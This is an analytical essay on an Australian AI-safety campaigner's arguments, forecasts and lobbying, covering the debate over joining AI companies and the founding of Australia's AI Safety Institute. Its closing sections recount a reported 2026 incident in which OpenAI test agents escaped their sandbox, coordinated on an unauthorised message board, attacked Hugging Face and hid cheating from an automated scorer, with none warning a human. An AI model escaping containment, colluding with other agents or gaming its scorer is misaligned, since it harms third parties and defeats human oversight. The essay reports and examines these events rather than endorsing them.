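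A user called Dicentra made the fullest case for joining an AI company. Dicentra argued that cautious employees can gain experience that qualifies them for later government jobs, influence their colleagues, and blow the whistle on dangerous practices. They may also earn money to give away. If they all stay out or resign, the remaining staff will be less cautious on average, which Dicentra called "evaporative cooling". However, Dicentra also wanted a pause and thought that most people could not achieve these things.

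Kyriacos replied that a career plan is worthless if powerful AI arrives first, and that people who join a company for experience will find reasons to stay. He had tried to change the culture of several organisations and found it somewhere between extremely hard and impossible. Even members of OpenAI's board had failed to do so and lost their seats. He had been a whistleblower at the media company News Corp, and did not expect many people to accept how much whistleblowing would disrupt their lives. He thought more newcomers would adopt a company's views than would ever blow the whistle on it.

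Dicentra answered that board members are a poor test, since they have other jobs and rarely see the staff, and that several OpenAI employees had spoken out. One whistleblower might do more good than several recruits who grow less cautious do harm. Dicentra's reply is the strongest because it rests on something that happened. Kyriacos may still be right to doubt the numbers, and nobody in the exchange had counted how many cautious recruits became less cautious after a few years. He had suggested elsewhere that 80,000 Hours track the people it sends to AI companies, which would be the way to find out.

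He has also warned that such jobs could damage a person's career if the public turns against AI. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, found this puzzling. He argued that someone who expects powerful AI soon should care more about making it go well than about a hypothetical job search, and that experience at a leading company makes a person highly employable. Larks added that bankers kept well-paid careers after the 2008 financial crisis despite public anger. Kyriacos expected far worse unemployment this time, perhaps a rise from 5% to 15% in three years. Larks replied that the American rate had risen from 5% to 10% in about two years, or 2.5 percentage points a year, compared with 3.3 in Kyriacos's scenario.

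### How the forecasts turned out

Kyriacos put the chance at about 75% that steering effective altruists into AI companies would become a contentious issue in the community within a year. Lorenzo, a commenter, objected that it had been contentious for years, so Kyriacos defined his prediction as at least ten forum posts on the subject in the following year, with more than 100 comments between them. A commenter who later did a quick search found only one post that probably qualified.

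He also gave a 60% chance that 80,000 Hours would list no OpenAI jobs in 2026. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* page showed 30 open roles in safety, policy and security, so this forecast failed too. But the charity had moved some way towards his position, writing on the same page that it had concerns about OpenAI's record and did "not recommend almost any roles" there.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. His two forecasts average 0.46, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50% each time. Two forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by, but in both he expected the movement to turn against the companies faster than it did.

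His boldest prediction, made in 2024, was that virtually everyone reading him would become a pause advocate by 2029, and that the only question was when. Some people have moved in that direction. One attendee at a conference of the campaign group PauseAI wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that they had joined in lobbying and a protest and become more supportive of the group's approach. But people can also grow more alarmed about AI without becoming pause advocates. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) describes an "all-hands-on-deck situation" and a good chance of transformative AI within five years. The charity responded by dropping experienced roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change from its board. It did not call for a pause or announce any change to its listings at AI companies.

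### The debate in late 2026

Kyriacos told politicians that governments would have to impose a pause because companies would not give up their competitive position by halting voluntarily. Anthropic has since provided a small exception. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. The delay is due to end in January and does not depend on public consent or a proven level of risk.

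Critics quickly questioned how much it would achieve. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This criticism applies to a short pause by one company and is little evidence against a long pause that binds every company. If anything, it supports Kyriacos's view that voluntary restraint is not enough, but it doesn't answer Stein-Perlman's question of how to get the others to stop.

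Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* argues that self-interest gives military powers a reason to agree to a moratorium. They may want superintelligence for the advantage it would bring, but none of them wants to lose control of its own weapons. The article concedes that these are difficult times for such a treaty. Even with this shared interest, each government would have to believe that the others were keeping to the agreement, and a secret training run would be most tempting when everyone else had stopped.

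## Why does he favour public campaigning, and what has it achieved in Australia?

Kyriacos wants governments to impose a pause, so someone has to persuade them. He thinks AI safety has less money, talent, political capital, technology and time than the companies it hopes to restrain. "We have only one distinct advantage: support from the general public," he wrote. He believed that almost nobody was turning this support into meetings with politicians, so a little extra effort could achieve a lot. He has called advocacy possibly the lowest-hanging fruit in AI safety, and proposed that more than 40% of the field's resources go into making national governments take seriously the chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of AI progress, will happen within three years.

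### How strong is public support?

The companies have more money. In *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) puts OpenAI's spending on research and development at US$19 billion in 2025. But AI safety now has more political capital than it did, so public support is no longer its only advantage. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, called on the American government in July 2026 to start planning a coordinated slowdown.

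As evidence of that support, Kyriacos told politicians about a poll in which 63% of Americans backed regulation to stop companies building superintelligence. Elsewhere, when a commenter cited a survey on attitudes to technology companies, he replied that some surveys "measure prompted attitudes rather than salient ones". The same doubt applies to the 63% figure, because people may tell a pollster that they want AI regulated and then not think about it again for a year, let alone vote on it.

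Australian politicians have at least noticed that the public is uneasy about AI. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave as an assistant minister in July 2026, Charlton said that low public trust was the greatest threat to the country's success with AI. But people can distrust AI without wanting to halt it, and Charlton wants to make it safer so that more people will use it.

What people do shows how much they care about an issue better than what they tell pollsters, and the figures from PauseAI's Australian branch are small. In September 2025 its petition to the House of Representatives collected 168 signatures in 30 days. At a festival stall that November, 34 people stopped to talk for more than a minute, and two of them submitted a selfie for a photo petition. The branch's newsletter had 70 subscribers in January 2026. Results from an unknown volunteer group can't measure national opinion,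 but they are what one would expect if public support were broad but shallow.

### Is anyone else doing it?

Kyriacos was right that few people lobbied on AI safety when he began. Akash, who then worked at the Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in Washington in May and June 2023, many arranged through a mass email. Most of the AI governance people he had consulted beforehand had never spoken to a staffer.

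Other groups have since taken up public campaigning. *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, by leticiagarcia, describes work by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an independent regulator and licences for large training runs. The group was also expanding in the United States. Supporters credited it with two House of Lords debates on superintelligence, but one sceptic was unimpressed because the Lords has little power and debates five to ten issues every working day.

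Kyriacos wanted a new organisation, like Results Australia, devoted to lobbying by ordinary citizens. He thought PauseAI concentrated on protests and the media, and he leaned towards keeping lobbying separate from that work, though he was unsure. PauseAI's founder, who posts as joepio, replied that protests were only the visible part of its work and that, in joepio's experience, most of its results came from volunteers quietly writing to politicians and meeting them. Protests attract more volunteers, who can then lobby, and they make the group's name familiar to politicians. Greenpeace has combined protests and lobbying for decades.

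The Australian branch's results give joepio's view some support. The Nine newspapers covered its Melbourne protest in February 2025. Later that year, by the branch's own account, volunteers' emails and a question at a public meeting prompted five politicians to sign the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence. Signing is easy for a politician, but it is a public commitment on the issue Kyriacos cares about most. Getting the signatures took only a handful of volunteers. This supports his advice to contact politicians, but it also suggests that contacting them can work without much public support.

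### Hammers and nails

Few people in effective altruism had tried public campaigning, which Kyriacos explained with the proverb "Hammers love Nails". He argued that EAs are good at research, so they see a need for more of it. Research also has status among the people whose approval they want, while many of them find protesting outside an AI company embarrassing. He advised anyone considering a career in AI safety to spend a lot of time asking themselves what really motivates them.

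A commenter replied that this bias works in both directions, since people drawn to action probably overrate protest and underrate research. Kyriacos, a former marketer, could easily have this bias, because he thinks the movement neglects the kind of work he is good at. He could still be right, but guessing at people's motives can't show whether one more campaigner would do more good than one more researcher.

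Funding restrictions were an obstacle as well as personality. Kyriacos said that his Long-Term Future Fund grant did not cover emailing politicians. Linch, who was not speaking for the fund, agreed that the fund probably couldn't pay for lobbying or anything close to it. Linch didn't want the grant to push Kyriacos into less useful work and offered to look for another arrangement. If the main funders can't pay for lobbying, there will be few lobbyists, even if EAs admire them.

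A later EA Forum post, *The current bottleneck is political will*, makes a similar case but is more positive about research, which it credits with finding dangers nobody had thought of.

### Twenty-one emails

Kyriacos himself tried lobbying. His first seven emails to politicians produced two meetings, and his first 19 produced four. At his last count he had sent 21 emails and still had four meetings, a success rate of 19%. The sample is tiny, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 42%. He had planned to report again after 50 emails but seems to have almost stopped after the 19th.

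Kyriacos got a meeting with the Assistant Minister for Defence by sending one email. At his request, the Assistant Minister agreed to write to the minister responsible for AI and ask for an AI Safety Institute. He also seemed to accept that Australia should not have fully autonomous AI weapons. Kyriacos says he got a small commitment from each of his four meetings, but doesn't say whether anyone kept them. His record shows that an ordinary citizen can get a hearing and a promise, but it includes no resulting policy change.

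He posted the email so that others could copy it. In it, he introduced himself as someone who lived near the politician's electorate, then moved from familiar worries, such as disinformation and lost jobs, to the danger of superintelligence. He wrote that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had raised the alarm. He called for a pause, which he said would have to be international, but his immediate request was smaller. He wanted the government to follow through on the declaration Australia had signed at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 by creating an AI safety body, like those it has for plane crashes and tsunamis.

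The email also contained a mistake. Kyriacos wrote that forecasters in 2020 had expected AI to pass university entrance exams by 2050, and that GPT-4 did so in March 2023. A commenter looked up the question on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that the same system also had to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences about as well as people do, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. GPT-4's exam results didn't meet those conditions, so they didn't show that the forecasters had been wrong by 27 years. An adviser who checked the claim might reasonably have trusted the rest of the email less.

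### Selling the institute and the pause

The email followed a strategy that Kyriacos took from *The Long and the Short of It*, a marketing study by Les Binet and Peter Field. They argue that a company needs two kinds of advertising. One creates urgency and sells the product now, while the other builds associations that lead people to buy it years later. For AI safety in Australia, he wrote that campaigners should push for an AI Safety Institute now while keeping existential risk and a global pause in people's minds. He thought the only real question was how to divide the effort between the two.

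He also looked for allies outside AI safety. He and Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, met the president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors and were surprised by how much they agreed on. Both sides worried about deepfakes, unemployment, developers who face no liability for harm, and the pace of AI progress. Kyriacos called voice actors "the canary in the coal mine" and expected more unions to follow. He proposed creating jobs for a partnerships manager to deal with such groups and a volunteer coordinator to give worried members of the public something useful to do, such as writing to politicians.

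A coalition like this would be large, but its members would want different things. A voice actor who wins payment for cloned voices and a ban on deepfakes may have no further reason to campaign, even if companies keep building more capable models.

### Can mass outreach backfire?

In 2023 Kyriacos reposted a newsletter from the Campaign for AI Safety, founded by Nik Samoylov, and said he fully endorsed the organisation. The campaign had $2,073.24 in its account. It was testing billboards and arguments in surveys, and had a trial advertisement on two radio stations in Cairns. Samoylov had noticed that a radio advertisement has to mention AI several times because some listeners tune in halfway through.

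Kyriacos added that it was too late to debate whether anyone should do mass outreach on AI safety, because it was already happening. One reader, who liked that messages were being tested, called this "a very hostile statement". The reader feared that careless campaigners could seriously harm later efforts, because policy and politics are complicated. Kyriacos's point doesn't address that worry. If outreach will happen anyway, people may have a reason to help do it well, but it doesn't follow that there should be more of it.

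The writer of another reply said there were only "a few months" to get a pause in place for a 90% chance of survival. This was almost certainly not Kyriacos, because the writer denied having written the disputed line, which was his. The claim was still risky to make in public. More than three years have passed without a global pause, and campaigners who set short deadlines will find it harder to be believed next time.

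A contributor to the forum's debate on pausing AI raised a more specific danger, with moderate confidence. Under strong public pressure, AI companies might put their effort into looking good instead of doing what is safe. This is plausible, though companies that feel no pressure have less reason to spend money on safety. Campaigners can reduce the danger by demanding things that outsiders can check, such as independent tests.

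### Who can take credit for the Australian AISI?

When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources began setting up an "AI Advisory Body", Kyriacos took it as a sign that Australia would get an AI safety institute. He put the chance at about 30% within nine months, 50% within 12 and 80% within 18. The government announced an institute on 25 November 2025, which was within 18 months if he made the forecast after late May 2024, and within 12 if he made it after late November 2024.

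A commenter was sure that lobbying by Australian effective altruists had contributed to the advisory body. Kyriacos thought there was a 75% chance that they had brought it forward, but he was unsure by how much: "Maybe 6 months? I honestly have no clue."

Campaigners had certainly asked for an institute early. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) presents the institute as a response to calls dating from 2023. Kyriacos's email still mentions a day job in start-ups, so he was also lobbying before his grant began in May 2024.

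But the government had other reasons to act. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, told journalists that Australia had committed in Seoul in May 2024 to creating an institute. Australia was also among the first ten members of an international network of such institutes, along with the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) adds that the governing Labor Party had promised an institute before the election. Given these commitments to voters and allies, the government would probably have set one up eventually even without Kyriacos's campaigning. Campaigners may have brought it forward or kept it from being dropped, but the announcement came 18 months after Seoul, so any speed-up is hard to see.

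The institute began work in 2026 under the philosopher Kate Conroy. According to Charlton, it was testing frontier models in its first month, and in May it gained access to British and Canadian testing methods through agreements with their institutes. It is working with Gradient Institute to study what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, and it is supporting alignment research by CSIRO, the national science agency.

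Its budget is small. Weatherall puts it at A$29.4 million over four years, or A$7.35 million a year. Singapore spends about A$11 million a year on its institute and Canada about A$10 million, while Britain allocated about A$460 million to its own in a single spending review.

It is less clear whether the institute has brought a pause any closer. In a briefing written before the announcement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) called the institute a key element of Australia's approach to regulating AI, but it is not a regulator. At the announcement, Ayres said that any rules made now would be out of date within six to twelve months. Charlton said that "the point of AI safety is not to slow the future down". In Binet and Field's terms, the institute was the product on offer, and the government may feel that accepting it was enough.

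The minister's response to PauseAI's petition supports this reading. Its 168 signatories wanted compulsory independent safety tests for frontier models and Australian support for a treaty to pause development. The minister declined to commit to either and pointed to voluntary measures. PauseAI lists his answer under December 2025, the same month it celebrated the institute as the first of its three policy goals to be met. The other two goals, a treaty and guardrails, are roughly what the petition requested.

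### Jobs and public concern

Kyriacos expected job losses to turn the public against AI. He once saw a good chance of 15% unemployment in less than two years, caused mainly by digital agents. He also predicted that at least 80% of the world's travel agents, who number about three million, would lose their jobs within three years, although in another post he had said only that there was a reasonable chance of 50% losing them. Commenters replied that travel agents had already survived booking websites, because some customers like to deal with a person, and that American unemployment had risen by only 0.7 percentage points in the nearly two years since ChatGPT's release.

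The unemployment forecast seems to have failed. In September 2026, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) still linked to a story about a bill to fund jobs "if the technology causes mass unemployment". The deadline for the forecast about travel agents may not have passed yet.

His prediction about public concern was more accurate. He expected AI products to keep improving while worry stayed flat, until capable agents arrived around 2026 and worry rose at least as much as it had after ChatGPT. One commenter thought the flat period was easy to explain, because people worry when AI visibly changes something, and little had changed for the average person since 2022. Both views fit the events of summer 2026, when AI agents did something that was hard to ignore.

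### The Father's Day script

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For Australia's Father's Day, in September, Kyriacos had Anthropic's chatbot Claude write a script about the incident for him to read to his extended family. He posted the script for others to adapt.

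The script's main figures are right. METR (2026), a research group that investigated with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The script's figure of 70,000 messages includes files as well as messages. Its claim that no agent warned a human is also supported. Platformer reports that the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered warning a human, but none in which an agent did.

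Other details are less accurate. According to the script, the agents wanted to hide their cheating from "the humans checking their work", but their target was an automated scorer, which did not check for that kind of cheating. The script says "these agents" were released about 14 months earlier, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the main culprit was an internal research model that the company had not released. In the script, the employees ask the industry to slow down, but their letter asked the American government to plan for a slowdown. The reassurance that "the agents got caught" is too generous to OpenAI, which by Kahn's account took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack.

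The script also leaves out most of what OpenAI did wrong. It tells the family that nobody programmed the agents to do this and that "It just emerged", but OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that the story of rogue machines distracts from the real problem. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, similarly objects that words such as "wanting" can suggest that the systems are sentient and draw attention away from the company's failures. Kahn accepts the point about accountability but defends human-like language as a way to help people without technical training understand the incident, which was Kyriacos's purpose.

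One sentence about OpenAI's safeguards would have answered much of this criticism and given the relatives something to be angry about. The script explains why Kyriacos is worried, but it doesn't ask anyone at the table to write to a politician, the step he had urged on everyone else.
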